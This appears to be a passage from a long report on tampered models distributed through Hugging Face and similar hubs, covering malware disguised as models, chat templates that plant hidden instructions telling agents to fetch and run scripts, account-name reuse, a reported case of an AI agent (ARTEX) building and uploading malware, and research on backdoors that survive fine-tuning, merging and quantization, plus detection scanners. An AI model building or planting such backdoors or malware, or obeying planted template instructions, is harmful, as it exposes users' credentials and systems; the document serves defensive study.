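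Some attackers upload malware under a model's name without including a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model, found on 30 March, whose only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte file, far too small to be a usable language model. It had been online for three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

A larger campaign with the same lure began in September. Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The most popular repository contained a script that used the victim's graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. The script disguised itself as a Linux system process, restarted when stopped, and deleted rival mining programs. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

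The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards. A small test model is a sensible lure for them, because someone who only wants to check that a server works has little interest in the model's answers. If the user had allowed custom code, the attacker's code ran before any model loaded. Distributors of tampered models usually need to keep them useful, but an attacker using this method does not, because the attack has succeeded by the time the victim notices that there is no model.

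Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy from another account was still available.

On 24 November JFrog reported a malware campaign on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog had high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malware. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

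The agent's first upload was presented as a version of Meta's Llama but contained code to steal passwords and access keys from servers. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys and database password to Hugging Face. The upload also had a chat template designed to break out of the restricted engine and run code, so the attacker used this settings file to deliver malware rather than to influence the model's answers.

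Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model. It had no weights, so scanners that look for dangerous weights files had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Only two of the thirteen repositories posed as language models. The agent had used nine others to test how software loads a tokenizer and two to receive stolen data. JFrog found no sign that a real victim's data had arrived.

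### Settings changed after the upload

In the Malspark scan, Düzgün checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones, all GGUF models advertised as uncensored. That is about one in 650,000 repositories, or one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. Both figures cover only the kinds of tampering he looked for. The scan included 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

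Two of the models came from a new account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows program after the weights, in a part that the software for running GGUF files does not read. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It started only if the victim ran a command, not when the model was loaded. The model printed this command at the beginning of its answers only because the chat template instructed it to.

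Mir2k uploaded the two files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and added that instruction later. Faisal reports that the account replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The first replacement looked for the model file in one fixed folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile, which would have made the command work on more computers.

A user who checked either template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, although the hidden program was already in the file. Hugging Face's virus scan was unlikely to help, because it covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the Mir2k models was a version of a 9-billion-weight model, which takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

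The other three models came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. When a user opened a question in a very common way, their template added a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The model may often have failed to carry out the instruction, since agents using a much larger Qwen3 model followed hidden instructions less than a fifth of the time in the tests by Fogel and colleagues.

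All five models were still online when Düzgün published his findings on 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick confirmed this through the hub's interface on 29 November. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama that day. KIberblick found that the file's cryptographic fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published.

### How victims find the files

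The simplest lure is a familiar name. Anyone can put "Qwen2" or "Llama" in an upload's title without the laboratory's permission, and honest volunteers do so to tell users which model they compressed. Account names can also mislead. PoisonGPT was uploaded under the misspelled name "EleuterAI", and the fake Privacy Filter came from Open-OSS, an account whose name resembles that of OpenAI's gpt-oss models but which does not belong to OpenAI.

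ThreatRoundup reports that the Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November, twelve of them empty and named after models that people expected laboratories to release. One was called Qwen4-27B, according to KIberblick. An account that already holds the expected name can upload a file within minutes of the real release, when many people are searching and few trustworthy compressed copies exist. Hugging Face disabled the two working models before anyone could see whether the plan would work.

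A high place on the hub's trending list attracts people who were not looking for a particular publisher. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that of the 667 accounts that had liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, which together account for 98.5% of the likes. Hardly any popular model would get almost all its likes from accounts with such names, although real people choose them too.

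The fake accounts also led investigators to another account, which some of them followed. It had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with nearly the same malicious script. The repository titles used the names DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude, and one advertised an uncensored model.

The promise of fewer restrictions works differently from a copied name, because users who want an uncensored model already expect to get it from a stranger. All five models in the Malspark scan were offered with this promise, but the promise alone is a poor test for malware. If the hub still had the 6,500 such models that Stokel-Walker reported for July, the five would have made up only about one in 1,300 of them.

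An attacker can also take over an abandoned account name that software still trusts. This is the variant in MITRE's catalogue. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025) showed that this is possible on Hugging Face because the hub identifies a model by its account name and model name, and makes the account name available again when an organisation deletes its account.

If the organisation deletes its models, software that depends on them stops working, and the people who run it will probably investigate. A transfer of ownership is more dangerous because the software may never stop working. For example, a company that buys another may move the models to its own account and delete the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so customers' software keeps working without an update. If an attacker then registers the old account name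 and recreates the model there, the redirection stops and the same software fetches the attacker's version.

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 found models from deleted accounts in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model that opened a remote connection, and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. This was a research demonstration, and the Google environment was a dedicated container with limited access. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. They also found reusable account names in thousands of open-source projects, which Google's checks do not protect.

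Reusing an account name would suit someone with altered weights better than it suits a thief with a fake model. Existing software would fetch the model automatically, so the attacker wouldn't have to attract users. But the replacement would have to work as well as the original, or customers would notice that their product had broken.

A break-in at the hub itself could affect even people who download from the laboratory's real account. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. In an early statement, made while it was still explaining the intrusion, the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). No source in this account connects the break-in to the malicious models described here.

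### Downloads are not victims

Düzgün's article has "more than 2,400 victims" in its title, but he explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. One person may download a file several times, automated systems can download it without anyone using it, and many people download a model and never run it.

The Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. A download could do harm only if the user got the version with the altered template, had a Windows computer, and trusted the model enough to run its command. If the downloads came from 1,200 people, half got the altered version, half of those used Windows, and one in twenty of the remaining 300 ran the command, the attacker would have infected 15 computers. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the example shows that infections can be far fewer than downloads.

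The download count continued to rise after the report, from 2,428 to 2,807 by 28 November. Some of the 379 later downloads may have come from people who wanted to study the malware, as many of PoisonGPT's few downloads apparently did.

Download counts can also underestimate the number of people affected. A company may download a model once, copy it to fifty computers and use it to serve thousands of customers. The number of affected users could also exceed 2,428, which Faisal treats as an upper limit. That figure leaves out the Ollama copy, which had 173 downloads of its own, and anyone who received the file from somebody else.

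The fake Privacy Filter's download count is almost useless for estimating how many victims it had. It showed about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, or nearly four every second. HiddenLayer concluded that both downloads and likes were "almost certainly artificially inflated", but its detailed published evidence concerns the likes. Its conclusion about downloads is still plausible, since somebody who created hundreds of fake accounts to make the model look popular would have had reason to inflate downloads too. Some real people probably found the model through the trending list, but HiddenLayer gives no estimate of how many ran the script.

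The fake Qwen2 campaign left better evidence of real infections, because the attacker earned money from them. Antipov reports that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 worth of a cryptocurrency called Pearl, or roughly 16 cents for each of the 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably from one group of servers, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. A few powerful servers could have produced much of the income, so the number of victims can't be determined from it.

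### The missing cases of tampered weights

The known examples of weights with a hidden behaviour come from researchers who disclosed the tampering, such as Mithril's PoisonGPT and the coding models that Paxton-Fear and Kaplan altered. This matches what MITRE and Semgrep reported in July.

A model's weights can contain malware without giving the model this kind of hidden behaviour. In EvilModel, a 2021 experiment cited by Düzgün, researchers stored a malicious program in the least significant bits of a model's weights. A separate program had to extract the malware and run it, so a real attack of this kind would belong with the code cases.

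The hub scans described above look for known malware, dangerous file types, suspicious templates and extra bytes after the weights. They weren't designed to find hidden behaviours, so they are poor evidence about whether models have them. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* similarly says that software that analyses code without running it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor that a model learned in training.

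How much a clean scan should change someone's mind depends on what it could have found. Let p be the chance, before the scan, that the hub contains at least one model with a certain kind of tampering. Let d be the chance that the scan would find such a model if there were one, and assume that the scan raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the new chance is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Someone who thinks a model is 50% likely to have been tampered with should lower that estimate to about 9% if a scan that catches 90% of cases finds nothing. If the scan catches only 5% of cases, the estimate falls to 49%, and if it cannot detect altered weights at all, the estimate stays at 50%.

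Testing weights across a whole hub would be much harder than reading templates. A template is usually a few pages of text, while the GGUF repositories in the Malspark scan contained 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal, an average of about 11 gigabytes per repository. The tester would also have to run the models and guess which questions might reveal a problem.

Users provide some evidence that scanners cannot. If a hidden behaviour appears in 0.5% of a model's chats and one in a hundred people who see it recognise it as suspicious, the chance of at least one recognition in 100,000 chats is over 99%, by the formula given earlier. For a milder slant that appears in 0.1% of chats and that one person in a thousand recognises, the chance is only about 10%. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the most popular models don't contain crude alterations that appear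 often. It is much weaker evidence about subtle slants, rare triggers or models with few users. A behaviour counts as a confirmed attack only if an investigator also shows that it was deliberate.

Attackers may also have left the weights alone because other methods get results sooner. Malicious code can steal passwords as soon as a victim loads the files. Whoever published the fake Qwen2 models earned thousands of dollars within about two months without supplying a working model. Mir2k improved its command in nine hours by editing a template. Training and testing new weights would have taken more work.

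Poor returns probably deter attackers more than the cost of training does, since Paxton-Fear altered a model for under 100 dollars. Someone who publishes a model with altered weights has to attract long-term users and may wait months for any income. If this explanation is right, malicious weights are missing from the record partly because they are rare, not only because nobody can detect them.

Chat templates are one example of such a method moving from research into crime. Düzgün notes that the company Pillar Security publicly demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Hodgkinson's review of templates, published in January 2026, found nothing malicious, and the five models in the Malspark scan were only a few days old when Düzgün found them. Attackers seem to have taken about sixteen months to adopt the method, although earlier cases may have disappeared before anyone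 looked. No attack through altered weights has been confirmed in the more than three years since PoisonGPT, but nobody has done a comparable check of weights that would have found one.

The promise of quick money also explains only the behaviour of attackers who want money. A government or political group cannot make a model favour its position by using password-stealing or mining software. Such a group can wait for results, and it may value an alteration that leaves no readable code. The five cases in the table therefore provide little evidence about whether such a group has already published a slanted model.

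## What happens when the tampered model is changed again

A group that publishes a slanted model can no longer control what happens to it. A software company may fine-tune it for customers, a hobbyist may merge it with another model, and a volunteer may compress it for home computers. All three change the weights, usually for ordinary reasons, and the hidden behaviour may then fade, survive or appear for the first time.

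A distributor of a tampered model has to plan for later changes to the model. A behaviour that survives them also reaches people who have never heard of the original upload, much as a promotion can pass from a teacher model to its student models.

### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor alone

Suppose the college's software company downloads the model that recommends one lender and fine-tunes it on tutoring examples about history and algebra. None of the examples mention loans, so the training doesn't directly correct the recommendation. The recommendation may still fade, because the model uses the same weights for many purposes, and changing them to improve its algebra can also weaken the recommendation.

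Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one small step of clean training:

L′ ≈ L − η(b · c)

- L is the backdoor loss before the step and L′ the loss after it. A low loss means that the trigger reliably produces the hidden behaviour.
- η is the size of the step.
- b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, a list of how fast that loss would rise as each weight increased.
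- c is the same list for the user's own training loss. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to c.
- b · c is the sum of the products of matching entries.

In a model with two weights, the gradient of the backdoor loss might be b = (1, 0) and the user's learning rate η = 0.1. If the gradient of the user's training loss, c, is (0, 1), then b · c is zero and the training step doesn't affect the backdoor. If c is (−0.5, 1), the backdoor loss rises by 0.05 and the backdoor weakens. If c is (0.5, 1), the backdoor loss falls by 0.05, and the user accidentally strengthens the backdoor.

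Training on clean examples that contain the trigger works against the tampered behavior, because these examples pair the trigger with ordinary answers. A user is much more likely to have such examples when the trigger is a common topic than when it is a rare phrase. Users are therefore most likely to unknowingly train away the behavior when it has the kind of broad trigger that suits a distributor.

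The estimate holds only for a small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the two gradients at the model's last layer for a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews. The gradients' similarity was 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. This suggests that clean training should have helped the backdoor slightly, but attack success fell from 100% to 70%. With a trigger chosen to raise the similarity to 0.60, attack success stayed at 100%.

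### Experiments that disagree

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* had already shown that a backdoor can survive safety training. Later experiments with ordinary fine-tuning produced very different results.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents that use tools or browse websites. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent the user's information to an outside server. The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer would. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and at 100% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. The agents also became better at their ordinary work at first, so a developer would have thought the training was going well.

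*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. When the input was long enough, the tampered model revealed its operator's instructions. Fine-tuning the model on news classification reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model classified 91.55% of news items correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning, so a user could not detect the remaining backdoor from its accuracy.

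| Study | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Clean fine-tuning | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Retail service tasks, 50% poisoned | Airline service tasks and general tool use | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | Web browsing, 25% poisoned | The same data without the poisoned examples | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | Coding questions | News classification | About 40% |
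| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Software repairs, 50% poisoned | Other software repairs | 20% |

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on tasks similar to the original training, using data that did not contain their trigger. Wen and colleagues retrained a code-writing model to name the topic of news items, a task where the right answer is very short and never repeats the operator's instructions. An input of 64 tokens was also enough to trigger the behaviour, so some of the clean news items probably met that condition and trained the model to answer normally.

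Another of their tests supports this explanation. They added correctly answered examples that met the length condition to the poisoned training set. As the number of these examples rose from 20 to 100, attack success fell from 96.9% to 78.1% for a trigger that required an exact length, but only from 98.0% to 94.9% for one that accepted any input above a minimum length. They did not test what caused the larger fall to 40%.

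Results from Zhan and colleagues make the contrast harder to explain. Zhan and colleagues also worked with agents, poisoned half the examples and fine-tuned on closely related tasks, yet attack success fell from 100% to 20%. It fell to 8% on a smaller model and 7% on a larger one. A high share of poisoned examples and similar clean data are therefore not enough to preserve a backdoor.

Differences in how the researchers counted successes may explain part of the gap. Boisvert and colleagues counted a task as a success if the agent leaked data at any point, while Zhan and colleagues looked at a single continuation of each test conversation. An agent that met the trigger at ten steps, with an independent 20% chance of leaking at each, would leak at least once in about 89% of tasks.

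Both groups also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded an agent for completing retail tasks without the trigger. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. Zhan and colleagues found similarly small changes in most of their tests. In another, attack success rose from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 test inputs this could easily be chance.

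None of these four experiments tested a political or commercial slant. A slant on a common topic may be easier to remove by accident, because more users have training examples that touch on it.

### What it costs to make a backdoor last

Cui and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning. Backdoors made with their own method, which searches for trigger words whose gradient matches that of ordinary training, kept more than 99% of their effect. But the attacker has to use whatever words the search finds, so the method is little use to an attacker who wants a topic as the trigger.

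Zhan and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and trained the model again before release, to strengthen the link between trigger and behaviour and adjust the weights so that clean fine-tuning would tend to preserve it. They used other examples of the same kind of work as the developer's data, but not the data itself. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on the model with 7 billion weights, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor. The figures were 21% and 8% on a model with 3 billion weights, and 37% and 7% on one with 30 billion.

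An attacker would have struggled to get people to use these models because they performed poorly. The original model with 30 billion weights solved 101 of 300 software problems. Planting the backdoor reduced this to 20, and the extra training reduced it to 16.

The hardened version of the 7-billion-parameter model also had a false trigger rate of 5% at release. A user who tried it on 20 ordinary inputs would have had a 64% chance of seeing it try, at least once, to send out a file of passwords and keys. After the developer's own training, the researchers saw no false triggers in 100 tests. The tampering was therefore most likely to be discovered before that training, when a developer would be deciding whether to use the model.

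### Adapters

A user can attach more than one LoRA adapter to a model. With two adapters at full strength, each altered table of weights becomes:

W + U₁V₁ + U₂V₂

If the second adapter contains a backdoor, the first does not dilute it. The two adapters may interfere with each other, but all of U₂V₂ is still present.

In LoRATK, an attack from 2024, the attacker trains one backdoor adapter and combines it with adapters for many other tasks, without training each combination. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* that such attacks assume shared datasets and closely matched tasks, which an attacker may not have.

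An attack called CBA starts from a public adapter whose training data is unavailable. It generates new examples of the adapter's task and uses them to train a heavily poisoned version. It then blends the poisoned adapter with the clean original. The parts that matter most to the ordinary task keep more of their clean weights, and the backdoor goes mainly into the rest.

On an adapter that judges whether text is safe, CBA and a simpler method that fine-tunes the public adapter on poisoned examples both had an attack success rate of 82.4%. CBA's false trigger rate was 6.8%, compared with 14.9% for the simpler method and 4.7% for the clean adapter. The results were worse when the trigger was a topic. A chatbot trained to disparage Joe Biden did so in 78.2% of triggered answers, but also did so on 34.5% of inputs that were not about him. That was less than half the simpler method's false trigger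 rate, but asking three ordinary questions would still have a 72% chance of exposing the tampering.

### Does merging dilute a backdoor or spread it?

In CBA the attacker does the blending before release. When users merge models themselves, they may weaken a backdoor without trying to. Averaging three models that share a base keeps only a third of each model's changes. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, treats merging as a defence for this reason.

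Dilution also weakened the attack in the CBA experiments. When the researchers averaged the poisoned safety adapter with the clean one, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with a high weight on the poisoned adapter, 39% with a medium weight and 16% with a low one.

An attacker who expects a model to be merged can compensate for it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged a tampered version of Llama 3 with two clean models trained for other tasks. An ordinary backdoor that had worked every time before the merge stopped working completely. For their own attack, they isolated the weight changes responsible for the backdoor, kept mainly the largest and doubled them. Averaging three models would then still leave about two-thirds of the original strength. After merging, this attack succeeded 100% of the time with the simplest merging method and between 92% and 97% of the time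 with three others.

The published model also has to perform well on its advertised task, or people are unlikely to merge it. The tampered model in this experiment scored 80.8% on that task, the same as an untampered one. An older attack that amplified the changes more crudely also survived merging, but its published model scored zero on the advertised task. Yuan and colleagues used a rare word as the trigger and a fixed output as the target. Their results are good evidence that a backdoor can spread through merging, but the experiment did not test whether a subtle slant would also spread.

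A tampered model can behave safely until somebody merges it with another model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, designed a model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger before it is merged. Its weights are very close to the point where it would stop refusing triggered requests, and merging moves them past that point. The attacker doesn't know which models a user will choose, so training simulates many possible partners, including ones that would make the backdoor especially hard to activate. The researchers report that the attack works with several models and merging methods. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes another attack on the safety training of merged models, and criticises earlier attacks for relying on triggers that a defence can detect.

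A hub that tested the upload for triggered misbehaviour would find nothing, because the behaviour appears only after merging, so somebody has to test the merged model. The attack also misses most potential victims, because it doesn't affect anyone who uses the model alone. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a very popular model, had just over 160 merged derivatives when Chen, Chen and colleagues counted them.

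### Behaviour that appears after compression

Compression is a better target than merging because so many people run compressed models. In the earlier quantization example, the scale was 0.02 and a weight of 0.094 got the code 5, as would any other weight between 0.09 and 0.11. If the scale stays the same, an attacker can move the weight anywhere in that range without changing the compressed model. Small changes like this across billions of weights can make two full-precision models behave very differently even though they compress to the same file.

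Suppose a hidden behaviour appears when the sum of two weights exceeds 0.19. The attacker publishes the model with both weights at 0.092, so their sum is 0.184 and the behaviour stays off. Quantization stores each weight as the code 5, which converts back to 0.10. The sum is then 0.20, so the behaviour appears.

Egashira and colleagues turned this into an attack on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a model to misbehave. They then quantized it and calculated how far each weight could move without changing its quantized value. Finally, they trained the full-precision model to behave normally, moving any weight that left its range back into it. The published model looked sound, but its quantized version wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen, or refused ordinary requests.

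The 2024 attack covered simple quantization methods, for which the attacker can calculate the ranges exactly. Many GGUF methods choose their scales by a more complicated search. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues estimated usable ranges from the rounding errors instead, and the attack worked on three models and nine GGUF types. The difference between the full-precision and compressed versions reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

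This kind of tampering suits an attacker who publishes full-precision weights and lets others compress them. An honest volunteer then creates the harmful file, and people trust it because of the volunteer's good reputation. If someone rebuilt the file from the published weights, as Patodiya did with the broken Ollama models, the two files would match perfectly because the volunteer converted the weights faithfully. An attacker who uploads the compressed file directly has less need for this tampering, but could still offer the harmless full-precision version to anyone who wants to inspect the model.

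The 2024 paper also proposed defending against this by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. In the example, noise that moved both weights from 0.092 to 0.089 would change their codes to 4 and their restored values to 0.08. Their sum would then be 0.16, and the behaviour would stay off. Too much noise damages the model, and whoever quantizes it has to remember to add the noise. Users can also test the quantized file they intend to run, since a good result for the full-precision model is weak evidence about the quantized one.

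### Weights that record the user's data

Fine-tuning a tampered model can also harm the person who does it, by exposing their training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues needed malicious code to capture this data, but Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that altered weights alone are enough.

Their method builds traps into the model. Consider one unit that computes w · x + b from its input x, and passes the result on only if it is positive. During training, a single example changes the unit's weights and its constant term b as follows:

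change in w = −ηδx

change in b = −ηδ

Here η is the step size and δ measures how much the unit's output contributed to the error. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x exactly. For example, if w changes by (−0.15, −0.40) and b by −0.5, the input was (0.3, 0.8).

Normally, thousands of examples change the same unit, so their traces mix. Feng and Tramèr designed units that respond to very few inputs and shut off after the first large update, so that later examples do not overwrite the captured one. An attacker can then recover the input by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which are easy to obtain if the victim publishes the new model. They also developed attacks for attackers who can only query the model.

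The experiments with these traps used fairly small text and image models, so the results are weaker evidence about today's large chatbots. The traps also work only if the user trains the altered layers. Training only a separate LoRA adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so this version of the attack would record nothing in them.

### Finding triggers that survive fine-tuning

Some backdoors survive further training because they do not depend on the user's task. The attacker links a trigger to a fixed internal representation (the list of numbers the model computes from a text) instead of to a particular answer. If a user later trains the model to classify reviews or detect spam, every input with the trigger still produces nearly the same representation, so it usually gets the same label.

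*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence around this weakness. Fine-tuning changes the model's representations but not the trigger words, so the method searches for the words. It looks for words that, when added to unrelated sentences, make their representations similar to each other and very different from what they were before. In a tampered version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, the average similarity between sentences was 0.69 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. The similarity between the same sentence with and without the trigger was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model.

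The user can then block inputs that contain the words, or retrain the model on examples that pair the words with correct answers. One backdoor still worked on 100% of film reviews after ordinary fine-tuning. Retraining with Patronus cut this to 7.7%, about the same as a clean model's 8.0% error rate, without reducing accuracy.

Patronus recognised at least 98.3% of the tampered models in every model family tested. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but with so few, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. Most of the tests used BERT-type models, and the only larger language model was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights. Patronus searches for particular words or word fragments, so it would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a topic or the length of a message. It was not designed to detect a slant that has no trigger.

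The table summarises how each change affects tampering and how good the evidence is.

| Modification | Effect on the tampering | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Ranges from almost no effect to a fall from 100% to 7% | Strong that backdoors can survive, weak for predicting which ones will |
| Clean fine-tuning of a hardened backdoor | 21–74% attack success remains in coding agents | Moderate; one study, with serious losses of quality in the largest model |
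| Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | Usually little change | Moderate; two studies, both of agents |
| Attaching a tampered adapter | Adds the backdoor to a sound model | Strong for fixed phrases; topic triggers often misfire |
| Merging an ordinary backdoor | Usually weakens it, sometimes to zero | Moderate |
| Merging a backdoor built for it | 92–100% attack success remains, or the backdoor first appears | Moderate for survival, weaker for dormant backdoors |
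| Quantization | Can switch on a behaviour absent at full precision | Strong; two studies and many formats |
| Fine-tuning a model that contains data traps | Stores some of the user's examples in the weights | Moderate; fairly small models |
| Retraining with triggers found by Patronus | Cuts attack success to about the clean level | Strong for BERT-type classifiers, weak for chatbots |

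## Testing a downloaded model for tampering

Fine-tuning, merging and compression do not reliably remove a backdoor, so a user who doubts a downloaded model has to test it. Comparing the files with the laboratory's release exposes an altered chat template or tokenizer. Altered weights are harder to test for, and what a tester can find depends on what they have to work with.

Someone who downloads a model can examine its weights and the numbers it computes while it answers, whereas someone using it through a company's website sees only the answers. If they also have a trusted copy of the base model, they can compare the two to look for changes. The training data would help most, because it contains the examples that taught the hidden behaviour, but a downloader rarely has it.

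### Benchmarks, questions and training data

A benchmark can reveal a hidden behaviour only if some of its questions trigger that behaviour. Even then, a few wrong answers among thousands barely change the score, so a single false fact like PoisonGPT's would be missed. Many benchmarks also check only whether the answer is right, so a correct answer that goes on to recommend a lender still gets full marks. Scores vary by chance too. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that can answer 70% of such questions will usually score between 67% and 73%, a range wide enough to hide the 0.6-point loss in the earlier student-loan example.

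A tampered model can score higher than its base. In one experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, an attacker planted instructions in a tool that a company used while collecting training data for an agent. Training on this data raised the agent's success at customer-service tasks from 23% to 44%, but also made it leak the user's information in every test that contained the trigger. A company that compared only task success would have chosen the tampered agent over the original.

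Questioning a model about its loyalties also works poorly. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques on their politically loyal models, and none detected the loyalty unless the tester knew which politician the models favoured. With that knowledge alone, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had another model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The figures were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These counts are very small, and about half or more of the poisoned conversations got lower ratings. At 12.5%, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, and only five got the highest rating. But finding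 a single conversation that encourages political violence is enough to start an investigation.

Less obvious examples are harder to find. Boisvert and colleagues screened their training data with four models built to flag unsafe content. When they had added the poisoned examples directly, none of the models flagged more than 8% of them, and the one that flagged the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service examples.

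### Drawing a trigger out of the model

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues presented a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It works because a model with a planted backdoor tends to memorise the poisoned training examples, including the trigger, more precisely than the clean ones.

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, because each may bring out different text.
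2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes those from the largest group as its search area.
3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model's internal behaviour changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
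4. **Test the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers to 24 simple questions with and without each candidate.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

- x is the candidate trigger and p is the question that follows it.
- A measures attention, or how strongly the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. In backdoored models this is unusually low for the real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the text.
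- H measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that leads to a fixed answer makes the entropy collapse.
- D measures divergence. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the model, after reading the candidate, gives to the answer it wrote without the candidate. The less likely that answer has become, the lower D is.
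- γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner looks for the lowest scores. It also penalises candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the last step checks whether the answers become much more alike when the candidate is present. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the share of programs with security flaws at least doubles.

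The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, in models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was either missing from the fragments from the second step or ranked below the top ten in the third. The scanner does not always need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to parts of it. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

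The experiments covered fixed trigger phrases. A topic such as student loans has no single phrase for the scanner to recover, although the memorised text might include a training example that names the lender, which a person could notice. The last step also depends on knowing what misbehaviour to look for. Neither of its two checks would recognise a political slant, so somebody would have to write a new check for it. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be only one part of a wider defence.

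Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on models they had tampered with themselves. Both detected fewer backdoors than the scanners' papers had reported. Microsoft's scanner might likewise do worse on models that somebody else has altered.

### False alarms across a whole hub

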